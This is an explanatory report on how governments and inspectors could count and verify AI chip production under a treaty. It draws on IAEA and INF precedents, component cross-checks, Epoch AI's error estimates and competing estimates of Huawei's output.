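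Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest version of the nuclear inspection system, which gives inspectors more power to investigate suspected secret sites. That is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts at serious violations to test it. The earlier version focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Counting chips only at declared fabs would have the same weakness unless inspectors also looked for secret ones.

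Baker concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments first developed secure inspection methods and a limited system that they could expand later. Krawec (2026) is less hopeful about inventories in the near term. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and rates a detailed hardware list for each data centre as low in feasibility, because no international body has the power to demand one. A production count would face the same obstacle but would need far fewer companies to cooperate.

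### How the IAEA lost its record of Iran's centrifuges

The nearest precedent for counting chips at the factory is counting centrifuges. The Iran Primer's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran* explains that, under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment, as well as monitoring that went beyond the usual safeguards. The IAEA continuously monitored the workshops that made rotor tubes, the spinning part of a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints used in some rotors. This let inspectors compare the number of centrifuges made with the number installed or in storage.

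The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) says that Iran kept the IAEA's cameras running for a time but withheld the recordings, promising to provide them at an unspecified later date. In June 2022 Iran removed the deal's monitoring equipment. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency has lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and still held, and that it "will not be possible to restore" this knowledge.

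Until June 2025, inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants, where more than 20,000 centrifuges stood in 125 cascades. They knew most of the centrifuges in use but no longer knew total production, so they could not calculate how many more were stored elsewhere or otherwise unaccounted for. A later visit to a workshop would show its machines and the parts left there, but not the parts already removed. Iran could have supplied its own production records, but inspectors would have had no independent record to check them against. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors, and destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop. They may also have destroyed any evidence inside.

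The attacks also interrupted uranium accounting. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which would contain about ten significant quantities. Since then it had not been able to verify the amount or location, and in February 2026 it still had no access to the damaged enrichment plants, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency had called the gap in its knowledge of centrifuges permanent, but it described the uranium gap as urgent. Inspectors had no recent total for centrifuges, but they did have a verified figure for the uranium stock from shortly before the attacks, and if Iran let them back in they could weigh and sample what remained and compare it with that figure.

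A break in a chip count could be just as damaging at first. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, chips made during one unrecorded year would account for 60% of it at the end of that year, but only 10% two years later. Inspectors could also reconstruct part of the record, because TSMC, the memory makers and the chip designers keep separate accounts in several countries. Reconstruction would be harder for a supply chain inside one country, such as the one China is building. Inspectors could reduce the risk by sending production data abroad as they collected it, as many IAEA cameras already do. A government that ended the monitoring could then not withhold the earlier records.

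## Reconciling the counts and measuring the error

Inspectors can use one supplier's records to check another's because an AI chip combines several components in fixed proportions, whereas an enrichment plant has to account for one material. A company that hid some of its good logic dies would also have to hide the HBM and packaging needed for them.

### A million packages counted three ways

Suppose a company declares that it made a million packages like the B300, with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks each. At a packaging yield of 97%, the plant had to start 1,000,000 ÷ 0.97, or about 1,030,900, packages. Suppose also that a logic wafer holds 63 dies, that 70% of them work, and that 14 packages fit on a packaging wafer (slightly fewer than the 16 in a perfect square grid). The company then needed

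logic wafers = 1,030,900 × 2 ÷ (63 × 0.70) ≈ 46,750

HBM stacks = 1,030,900 × 8 ≈ 8.25 million

packaging wafers = 1,030,900 ÷ 14 ≈ 73,600.

Now suppose that 75% of the dies actually work and the company conceals the difference. The same logic wafers yield about 147,000 extra good dies, enough to start another 73,600 packages and finish about 71,400 of them. (It is a coincidence that the number of extra packages matches the number of packaging wafers.)

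| | Declared | With the hidden packages | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 46,750 | 46,750 | none |
| Good logic dies | 2.06 million | 2.21 million | 147,000 |
| HBM stacks | 8.25 million | 8.84 million | 589,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 73,600 | 78,900 | 5,300 |
| Finished packages | 1,000,000 | 1,071,400 | 71,400 |

An inspector who counted only logic wafers would find nothing wrong. But the company also needs 7% more HBM and 7% more packaging than it declared, and other firms usually supply at least the memory. In general,

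finished packages ≤ 0.97 × the smallest of (good dies ÷ 2), (stacks ÷ 8) and (packaging wafers × 14).

Whichever component runs out first limits chip output, so a surplus of one component does not prove that anyone made extra chips. In 2025, for example, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they estimated Huawei's output at only 805,000 chips because the company lacked the HBM to make more.

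The cross-check misses hidden packages if all three suppliers have declared the components in them. For example, a plant could record good packages as rejects. The three counts would still agree because they include the dies, memory stacks and packaging wafers used in those packages.

The check also fails if the components come from outside the count. The 589,000 extra stacks are about a twelfth of what Samsung reportedly shipped to China in the month before the American controls took effect, and a buyer could have stored that many before monitoring began. A chip that uses another type of memory needs no HBM. Finally, the check relies on suppliers who keep separate records. A government that controlled the foundry, the memory maker and the packaging plant could make all three leave out the same 7%.

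### Matching components to the right chips

Inspectors also have to line the counts up in time. With the 10-week lag that Epoch AI assumes for logic, 10/13 of the dies behind a 13-week quarter's sales left the fab in the quarter before. Suppose a company sells 1,000,000 packages in one quarter and 1,200,000 in the next. The dies that leave the fab in the earlier quarter are enough for

3/13 × 1,000,000 + 10/13 × 1,200,000 ≈ 1,154,000 packages.

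With an eight-week lag and Epoch AI's split of one third to two thirds, the figure for HBM and packaging is about 1,133,000. An inspector would see enough dies for 154,000 more packages than the company sold that quarter, although nothing was missing.

The size of the correction depends on a lag that outsiders can only estimate. Epoch AI's FAQ also gives a lag of 12 weeks for logic, which raises the estimate from 1,154,000 packages to 1,185,000. The 16-week lag that Epoch AI assumed in an earlier analysis raises it to 1,255,000, assuming another 20% of growth in the following quarter, so the choice of lag can move the estimate by about 100,000 packages.

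The lag also differs between producers. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a bare wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The number of chips in production equals the rate of output multiplied by the time each chip takes, so a producer of 800,000 chips a year would have about 530,000 in production at any moment at SMIC's speed and about 200,000 at TSMC's.

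When output is growing quickly, timing can change an estimate several-fold. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Because CXMT would reach the higher rate only in December, its total for 2026 would be lower than the 360,000 wafers that 12 months at that rate would give. Epoch AI corrects for this growth and also allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip, so chips finished in 2026 use memory wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026. Together, the two corrections cut its estimate of Huawei's output from domestic HBM by three quarters.

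An inspector with dated records for each batch would not have to assume a lag. The plant could also close its books on one day and list unfinished wafers, dies and packages as stock.

### Unfinished and unsold chips

Analysts who start from sales miss chips that a company has made but not sold. To include these chips, Epoch AI uses Nvidia's balance sheet, which listed $8.8 billion each of unfinished and finished goods at the end of January 2026. Nvidia does not say how much of this is for AI chips. Epoch AI assumes 70–80%, the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from AI chips.

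Companies value such stock at production cost, not selling price. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make, so the 700,000 that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025 account for about $2.4 billion of the finished goods. Dividing that amount by the selling price of roughly $25,000 would give fewer than 100,000 chips. If three quarters of the other $6.4 billion was for AI chips, that share would represent about 750,000 B200s at Epoch AI's estimated production cost of $6,400 each, or somewhat fewer of the more expensive B300s.

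Unfinished goods are harder to convert, because a bare die uses part of a logic wafer but no HBM or packaging. Epoch AI estimates that 55–82% of Nvidia's unfinished AI chips had reached packaging. Its earlier analysis assumed half. Nvidia's fiscal year ends almost four weeks after the calendar year, so some of the components Epoch AI assigns to late 2025 probably belong to January 2026.

The H20 offers a rare test of this method. After the United States restricted its sale to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that by its estimate of the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. The Standard's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand* cites unnamed sources who gave the same range for Nvidia's inventory that July. This agreement supports Epoch AI's cost estimates, at least for this chip.

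By then the government had allowed Nvidia to sell H20s again. An analyst who counted the written-off chips as production should not count them again when Nvidia sells them. Epoch AI avoided this double counting for AMD's MI308X by counting the whole batch when AMD made it and leaving out the later sales.

Chips can also remain in stock for several quarters. The 700,000 H200s included about 100,000 sold together with an Nvidia CPU, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). Epoch AI had to guess when Nvidia made the H200s, and put 45% in the third quarter of 2025 and the rest in the other three. At six stacks each, the 700,000 chips contain 4.2 million HBM stacks. If inspectors overlooked them, enough memory for 525,000 B300s would appear to be missing.

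### How analysts calculate the error

Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a triangular distribution, in which values near the central estimate are more likely than values near either end of the range. A computer picks a random value for every input and calculates the result, repeating this 10,000 times. The median result becomes the estimate, and the middle 90% of results become the 90% interval.

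The table applies this idea to inputs from the worked example. It treats each range as a triangular distribution and gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Input | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die yield | 50–85%, most likely 70% | 10.5% |
| HBM price per gigabyte | $12–15 | 4.5% |
| Price of a 5 nm wafer | $16,000–19,000 | 3.5% |
| TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month | 2.9% |
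| Packages per packaging wafer | 14–16 | 2.7% |
| Packaging yield | 95–99% | 0.8% |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An outsider who starts from TSMC's revenue needs the wafer price and both yields, so the error in the number of chips is √(3.5² + 10.5² + 0.8²), or about 11%. Die yield contributes nearly 90% of the variance. Knowing the wafer price exactly would reduce the error only to 10.5%. The error is 4.6% when starting from spending on HBM and 4.0% when starting from packaging capacity.

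The 71,400 hidden packages in the example add 7% to output. That is less than one standard deviation for the logic estimate and less than two for either of the others, so an outsider could easily miss them. The real errors are larger, because these standard deviations assume that the outsider knows how much of each total went into this type of chip. In 2025, about nine tenths of leading-edge logic and 13% of packaging capacity went to other uses or stood idle.

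Epoch AI mostly calculates in the other direction, from chips sold to components used. According to Epoch AI, the main sources of uncertainty are the number of chips of each model, the components each chip needs and the conversion of inventory from dollars into chips. Some of these inputs are very rough. AMD held $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up 15% to 70% of it, or $375 million to $1.75 billion.

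Google's chips do not appear as inventory on its balance sheet, so Epoch AI estimated Google's TPU volume in early 2026 from a revenue forecast by its supplier, Broadcom. Epoch AI subtracted 40% of the $10.7 billion forecast to account for networking equipment and assigned 85% of the rest to Google. It then divided by estimated prices to get 441,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

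The three component totals help to test such guesses, because no group of companies can use more HBM, for example, than the world makes. In about 5% of Epoch AI's random draws for 2025, the four leading American designers used more HBM than the world made, so the inputs in those draws cannot all be right. Their use of packaging exceeded supply in about 0% of draws for the whole year, but in a much higher share for the first quarter of 2025, when they used nearly all of TSMC's capacity.

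### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

If each quarter's estimate is off by 10% in a random direction, the error in the total for four equal quarters is 10% ÷ √4, or 5%. But if the quarterly errors come from using the same wrong price all year, the total is also off by 10%. Timing errors move chips from one quarter to another, so they mostly disappear from a long-run total. This is one reason Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

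Random sampling shows how far the listed inputs could shift the result, but it can't correct a misplaced range or add a product the analyst left out. Epoch AI estimated Blackwell sales up to October 2025 at 2.54 million chips, below Nvidia's figure of 3 million. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it estimated 4.3 million, above Nvidia's 4 million. These errors partly cancel, so the total of 6.84 million is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million.

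Epoch AI's estimate and Nvidia's figures agree less closely on computing power than on the number of chips. If each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate comes to 10.7 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's figures to 11.5 million, a difference of 7%. Assigning revenue to the wrong chip generation causes little error in the chip count but more in the estimate of computing power.

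When Epoch AI revised its model of Google's TPUs to include a faster shift to newer versions, its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%. More random draws from the old model would not have revealed the problem, because that model had the wrong mix of products.

Comparing analysts' estimates is a useful check only if the analysts use different evidence. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 packaging wafers in 2025, close to JP Morgan's 52,000. Its estimate for Google is 81,000, close to Global Semi Research's 80,000 but well below JP Morgan's 96,000. JP Morgan lists the Google wafers under Broadcom, so its figure may include chips for other Broadcom customers, such as Meta. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether this explains the gap. They also cannot tell how much the close matches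 depend on analysts using the same suppliers and press reports.

Factory records would replace most of the ranges with counts. If clerical mistakes still left an error of 0.5% in the HBM count, the 589,000 extra stacks in the example would be 14 times that error, too many for an inspector to attribute to chance. The remaining danger would be false entries, such as good packages recorded as scrap. These would all skew the count in the same direction, so the errors would add up from month to month.

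### How many chips does Huawei make?

Huawei's output is the hardest for outsiders to estimate because neither the company nor its suppliers disclose much about production. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) compared five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, from SemiAnalysis, Bloomberg, Bernstein, the Financial Times and the US Commerce Department. They converted Huawei's chips into B300-equivalents, counting a 910C as about a fifth of a B300 and a 910B as about a tenth.

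The estimates ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's figure, the highest, was about 50% above Bloomberg's. Both were small compared with American production, and IFP's follow-up report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), still put China's output at only 1–4% of the American total. The table adds Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, converted in the same way.

| Estimate | 2025, in B300-equivalents | 2026, in B300-equivalents |
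|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 40,000 (200,000 chips) | none |
| Bloomberg | 95,000 | 160,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 146,000 (805,000 chips) | 62,000 (about 300,000 chips) |
| Epoch AI | about 140,000 (800,000 chips) | about 230,000 (1.5 million chips) |

Epoch AI bases its Huawei sales data on other analysts' estimates, so its figure for 2025 does not independently support SemiAnalysis's. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 refers to how many advanced AI chips Huawei could make, and the Washington Examiner noted that other estimates were closer to a million. Patel and colleagues, who produced SemiAnalysis's estimate, consider the official figure far too low.

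The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis counted finished chips. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. At a tenth of a B300 each, 1.6 million dies equal exactly the 160,000 B300 equivalents in the table, so that figure seems to assume that every die goes into a working chip. If a quarter of the packages failed, it would fall to 120,000.

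Analysts also disagree about how many dies Huawei got from TSMC. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that the think tank CSIS put the number at more than two million and said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, two million dies would make 750,000 910Cs, while SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.9 million would make almost 1.1 million. For dies made in China, Adamson and colleagues cite yields from 5% to 20%, so two analysts who assume the same number of SMIC wafers could still reach chip counts that differ by a factor of four.

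The forecasts for 2026 differ even in direction. SemiAnalysis expected output to fall once Huawei had used up its foreign HBM, while Bloomberg's sources described a plan to expand. Epoch AI went through Huawei's possible sources of memory one by one:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stored Samsung HBM, with some help from HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
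| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese producer XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two forecasts of domestic HBM supply are fairly close. SemiAnalysis expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, although each of those needs eight stacks and Epoch AI's version of the 950DT needs only four. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR. Huawei designed it for reading prompts, which can be done with slower memory, and so avoided the shortage that was expected to limit its output. SemiAnalysis's memory check worked for 2025 but left out half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

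That estimate also has weak points. The 750,000 comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of 1.5 million, but that figure was also Huawei's expectation, so the two may have the same origin. The 240,000 chips with domestic HBM also look optimistic, given Downing's report that no Chinese company had HBM in volume production by late November. Without them, the total would be 1.26 million.

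The stored HBM shows how quickly errors grow in a leftover. Epoch AI starts with the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought before the controls and assumes that 80%, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei had already made. At an 80% packaging yield, these used

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks.

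The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs at the same yield. If Huawei had received 70% of the original stacks, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000, and if it had received 90%, for 410,000. Changing the number of stacks received by about an eighth therefore changes the number of 910Cs by almost half.

Epoch AI gets from 280,000 to 430,000 chips by adding 150,000 chips' worth of stored memory that Huawei could have saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025. It estimated the amount smuggled from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

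Even so, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6% at the extremes of its intervals. Its forecast differs from SemiAnalysis's by about 170,000 B300-equivalents, or 2.5% of the American production that Adamson and colleagues expected that year. That gap is a small share of the world's supply, but it equals more than half a million H100-equivalents.

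Huawei's own statements do not settle how many chips it makes. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the company admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it could not meet demand, but that would be true at 300,000 chips and probably at 1.5 million. Physical evidence is also thin. Adamson and colleagues pointed out in October 2025 that most estimates of Chinese production rested on models of factory capacity, and that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean HBM. Taking apart a few Ascend 950s could show whether SMIC made the dies and which memory Huawei used, but not how many exist.

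## Checking what manufacturers declare

Outsiders disagree about Huawei's output because they have to infer it. Inspectors working under an agreement would have the manufacturers' own figures but would need to verify them. Baker sketched how they could do this, mostly with methods from nuclear arms control. The sketch shows that reliable checks are possible, but Baker does not recommend this particular system.

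| How a company could hide chips | Measures in Baker's design |
|---|---|
| Report fewer chips than the fab makes | Meters on the machines or their power supply, records of materials bought, checks on everything that leaves |
| Run undeclared machines inside a declared fab | Searches, checks of the floor plan, records of machines and materials bought, checks on what enters and leaves |
| Remove declared chips from storage or in transit | Random checks of serial numbers, cameras in warehouses and vehicles |
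| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction, or a waiting period until the chips are obsolete |

These measures differ in cost and in how much they reveal, so inspectors would have reason to begin with the least intrusive.

### Reports and the wafer log

The mildest measure is a regular production report. Each month a fab might declare how many wafers of each design it started, finished and scrapped, and who received them. The fab already has these figures, so reporting them would take almost no extra work, but it would reveal how much each customer buys.

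Inspectors can catch little with a manufacturer's report until they compare it with other evidence, and detailed reports are easier to check. Baker points out that if Russia declared only its total number of long-range missiles, a rival would have to know about many bases to prove the figure false. If Russia declared the number at each base, a single visit could disprove one of the figures. Similarly, an inspector could do little with a fab's monthly total but could quickly check a list of the wafers in each storage rack that morning.

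Inspectors could go further by auditing the fab's software log. A leading-edge wafer goes through about a thousand steps over roughly three months, so faking one wafer's history convincingly would take about a thousand consistent entries. Inspectors could pick entries and ask to see the wafers, which would show whether any had disappeared. They could also pick wafers on the production floor and look up their numbers in the log, which would expose wafers that the fab had kept out of it. If 1% of the wafers on the floor were missing from the log, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

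Many machines also keep their own counts, so to hide a batch, the operator would have to alter the records of machines from several suppliers as well as the central log. Baker's meters would add a count that the operator does not control. Meters on the power supply would be easier to install than meters inside the machines but less precise, because many machines draw a lot of power even when idle.

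Purchases of blank wafers offer a rougher check. Fabs use many blanks to test their machines, so a fab could hide production by declaring some of its production wafers as test wafers. A fab that bought 100,000 blanks and declared 20,000 of them as test wafers could make AI chips on 1,000 of those 20,000. At 21.4 packages per wafer, that is enough for about 21,000 packages like the B300.

The main drawback of a software audit is that the log contains the fab's recipes (the temperatures, gases and timings of each step) and its yields for each customer. Cryptography could protect much of this information. At the end of each day, the fab would compute a short fingerprint of the log and give it to the inspectors. A well-designed fingerprint reveals nothing about the entries, but if the fab later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint. Inspectors could then ask for a few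 hundred entries, with the recipes left out, and check them against the fingerprint. Like the electronic mailbox at some enrichment plants, this prevents the fab from rewriting its records before a visit. The fab could still enter false data, so inspectors would still have to look at wafers.

### Where the plant ends

Even a perfect log is of little use if it covers only part of the plant. Under nuclear safeguards, operators submit floor plans, and inspectors compare them with satellite images and with what they see and measure on site, both during construction and afterwards. At a fab, the same checks could reveal an undeclared cleanroom, an extra exit or a row of unlisted machines. They would also show inspectors which machines the fab has and how many, which a competitor could use to estimate its capacity. Most of the cost would come with the first visit, but inspectors would have to keep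 returning because fabs often add machines.

A case from China shows why the boundary matters. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The United States had placed one building, which works on advanced logic, on its restricted trade list. The other could import most equipment because it officially ran only older processes. Patel and colleagues consider the two buildings effectively one fab because of the track, but they do not show that restricted wafers crossed it.

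Suppose inspectors monitored only the first building, which starts and finishes 10,000 wafers a month. The second building could start another 1,000, send them to the first building for the steps that need its best machines, and bring them back to finish. The first building's records would still show 10,000 wafers started and 10,000 finished. At 63 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, the extra wafers would supply 6,300 two-die packages a month, before packaging losses. Either meters on the first building's machines or a counter on the track would reveal the extra work.

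The safest boundary would therefore include every building that wafers can reach without passing a monitored door. A link between buildings is not suspicious in itself, since TSMC also moves some steps between fabs. Boundaries are harder to draw when no track connects the sites. Patel and colleagues report that Pengjin High-Tech, a company not on the restricted list, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced logic. They link both companies to Huawei. Trucks could carry equipment across the street, or a supplier could deliver it to a warehouse for the buyer to move later. Inspectors would need a list of individual machines as well as buildings.

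The way a rule defines a process also determines which production lines it covers. American controls introduced in 2022 covered CXMT's most advanced memory process. In 2023 the US government changed how it measured the spacing of the circuits, and the process fell just outside the limit. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm without changing the underlying technology. If an agreement chose which lines to monitor by their advertised node, manufacturers could easily evade it by renaming their processes.

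### Cameras, seals and sample dies

Cameras and seals let inspectors rely on an earlier count. If they count the rejected dies in a box and close it with a tamper-evident seal, an intact seal on the next visit shows that no one has opened the box. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in this way, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In a fab, cameras could cover loading docks, wafer stores and scrap rooms, where they would reveal little about the manufacturing process. The equipment is cheap compared with a fab, but inspectors would have to review the footage and check the cameras for tampering.

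Because a seal cannot show whether the contents were labelled correctly, inspectors could compare sample dies with the declared designs. All wafers made with one set of masks carry the same circuits, so a few dies per mask set should be enough to expose an AI chip declared as a phone processor. Inspectors would need to test finished packages to find a chip declared as a cut-down model but with all its processing blocks switched on. They could also look for required security features. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists such checks among possible measures at fabs, along with limits on output and a rule that fabs make only authorised designs.

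Each sample die would cost about $400 if a $17,500 wafer yields 44 working dies. The laboratory work would cost much more, because analysts may need weeks to take a die apart layer by layer. It would also reveal more about the design than any other measure, and detailed images could help a competitor copy it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by measuring only the die's size and its connections to HBM, or by using a sealed instrument that reports only whether the die matches a reference sample.

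Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined ways to verify that no one has tampered with a chip during design or production. They concluded that no single technique gives enough protection and that the most critical chips should get the strictest checks. Simpler tests could be enough for a production count, because distinguishing an AI chip from a phone processor is much easier than finding a small malicious change in a circuit.

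### Inspectors in the plant and at the gate

Resident inspectors would work at the plant every day. The United States already keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and its slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector on site. At a fab, residents could notice a new machine or an unexplained night shift that a monthly visitor would miss. Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors interview employees, which could work because a hidden production line would need many people to keep quiet.

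Resident inspectors would also be well placed to spy. Under arms-control treaties, the host usually escorts inspectors and checks their equipment, and a fab could do the same. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so one post at each of 20 fabs would require about 100 inspectors.

Inspectors could instead stay outside and check everything that leaves. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, Russia. Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The treaty still let Votkinsk assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned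 SS-20. The Americans had to tell permitted missiles from banned ones without entering the factory.

Each side could station 30 monitors at the other's plant. According to Baker, they watched the perimeter with sensors or cameras, and anything big enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a few designated exits, with advance notice. At those exits, the monitors could measure and weigh it, and X-ray it if necessary. The rules also banned open underground passages and required advance notice of helicopters and cranes, except in emergencies. The arrangement still led to disputes. In March 1990, during an argument over a new X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, the Soviets moved missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them.

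Baker found no known major failure of the INF inspection system. Russia later developed a missile that the treaty banned, and the United States did not publicly accuse it until about five years after development began. But the inspections at the Votkinsk factory gate had ended in 2001, and they would have caught only missiles leaving that factory.

The method would need changes for chips, because INF monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. A cluster of 5,000 B300s contains 10,000 logic dies, which, unpackaged, would fit in a backpack, at about six litres and 14 kg. Weighing trucks would not help much, and inspectors would do better to guard the cleanroom exits.

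The legitimate traffic through the exits looks manageable. Epoch AI's estimate of 576,000 5 nm wafers from TSMC in the fourth quarter of 2025 works out to about 250 full pods a day, spread over several fabs. Inspectors could record and weigh every pod and open a few at random. Searching thousands of employees after each shift would be more expensive and less popular. Still, monitors at the exits would learn less about the manufacturing process than inspectors stationed inside. However, any dispute could hold up deliveries.

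### How much the checks would cost

Monthly visits would require fairly few inspections. If there are about 50 relevant fabs and packaging plants, they would add up to 600 a year. Baker notes that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections in both 2019 and 2020. Gate crews of 30 at every plant would require 1,500 people, more than five times the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021. At $200,000 per person, the crews would cost $300 million a year, as much as TSMC's 5 nm wafers alone brought in every three days in late 2025.

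Lost production could therefore cost far more than the inspectors. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost less than ten times as much as nuclear inspections, relative to the size of the world economy. But that estimate mainly covers data centres and assumes inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting it. Baker warns that costs could be much higher if inspectors had to stop the lines for a stocktake, as often happens at nuclear plants. This is a strong argument for sampling wafers while the fab runs.

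### Article VI and the rule that untracked production stops

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published its draft agreement in November 2025. This is the treaty text whose notes mention the 1,400 cameras. Under Article VI, which covers chip production, a new technical body would coordinate monitoring from the fabrication of logic and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly. It would then track each chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. The draft requires countries to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

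If inspectors cannot track a plant's chips, or have not yet begun to, the plant must stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts its monitoring. Plants that close or switch to other products remain under supervision until the body confirms the change. The agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, could also limit the total number of AI chips made each year to prevent countries from stockpiling them before leaving the agreement.

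The stopping rule addresses the problem the IAEA had in Iran, where monitoring ended but nothing obliged the centrifuge workshops to close. Under Article VI, a company that delayed the installation of cameras would lose sales, so it would have a reason to cooperate. A government that had decided to break the agreement could still keep its plants running, but the loss of monitoring would then be evidence of a violation, even if no one could prove that chips were missing.

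The rule could be very expensive on a line that makes both AI chips and phone processors, because inspectors who could not tell the two apart might have to stop the whole line instead of only the AI chips. MIRI thinks today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and specialised circuits, but the draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex that no one has written. Negotiators would probably find that annex harder to agree on than the article itself.

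Under Article VI, members could normally sell chips to one another, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus. MIRI's reason is that chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce new ones long after a country has left the agreement. If monitoring proved impossible, MIRI's fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that none were making AI chips. Shutting the fabs down completely would be easier to verify, because satellite images and electricity use can show whether a fab is running.

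### Reporting rules that already exist

Governments have already asked chipmakers for some of this information. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies for data on their stocks, orders, delivery times and largest customers. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government could compel companies that did not respond. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all sent data by the November deadline but withheld confidential details about individual customers. In January 2022 the department published combined results from more than 150 responses, which showed that chip users' typical stocks had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. The request showed that companies will hand over totals fairly quickly, but the department made it only once and no inspector checked the answers.

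Under the foundry rule of January 2025, which followed the Sophgo case, the Commerce Department presumes that a logic die made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption if the designer is on an approved list, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also report regularly on sales to designers that have only provisional authorisation. These reports give the government information about doubtful customers but not a total for production. The rule stayed in force when the department abandoned a broader set of AI chip controls in May 2025.

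In January 2026 the department began to consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, under new conditions. The blogger Scott Alexander lists several in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chipmakers must verify who their customers are and certify that the sites where the chips will run are physically secure. An independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. A product's sales to China also may not exceed half its sales to American customers. The laboratory test resembles the sampling that a treaty might use, but the limit on sales depends on the seller's own figures. The case-by-case policy still applied in early December 2026, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

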